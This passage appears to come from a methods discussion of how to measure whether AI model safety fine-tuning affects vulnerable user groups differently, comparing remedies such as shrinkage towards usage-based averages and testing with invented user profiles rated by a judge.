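| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate means for known groups | A group label for every user | Sensitive data, and imprecise means for small groups |
| An expected effect that depends on usage | A count of each user's conversations | Misses differences unrelated to usage |
| Recruiting more people from small groups | A way to find them | Exposes more people who may be at risk |
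| Reporting unpooled estimates as well | No extra data | More false alarms |
| Testing prompts with invented profiles | A judge that sees the profile | Real people may differ from the profiles |

*Evaluating Risk-Adjusted Hospital Performance Using Large-Scale Data on Mortality Rates of Patients* models a hospital's expected death rate as a smooth function of its number of patients. The model then shrinks a small hospital's estimate towards the rate for hospitals of similar size. An equivalent model for users would shrink a light user's estimate towards the average for other light users, and would need no private information.

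Invented profiles could provide the before-and-after comparison missing from *Safe for Whom?* without exposing anyone to a dangerous answer. An evaluator could ask a model each of the paper's 48 questions 50 times before safety fine-tuning and 50 times after, for a total of 4,800 answers. The study has nine profiles for each topic, so rating every answer for each relevant profile would take 43,200 ratings. The repeats would let the evaluator estimate the effect for every pairing of profile and question. Experts would still need to check a sample of the ratings, because repeats can't correct a judge's mistaken ideas about vulnerable people.
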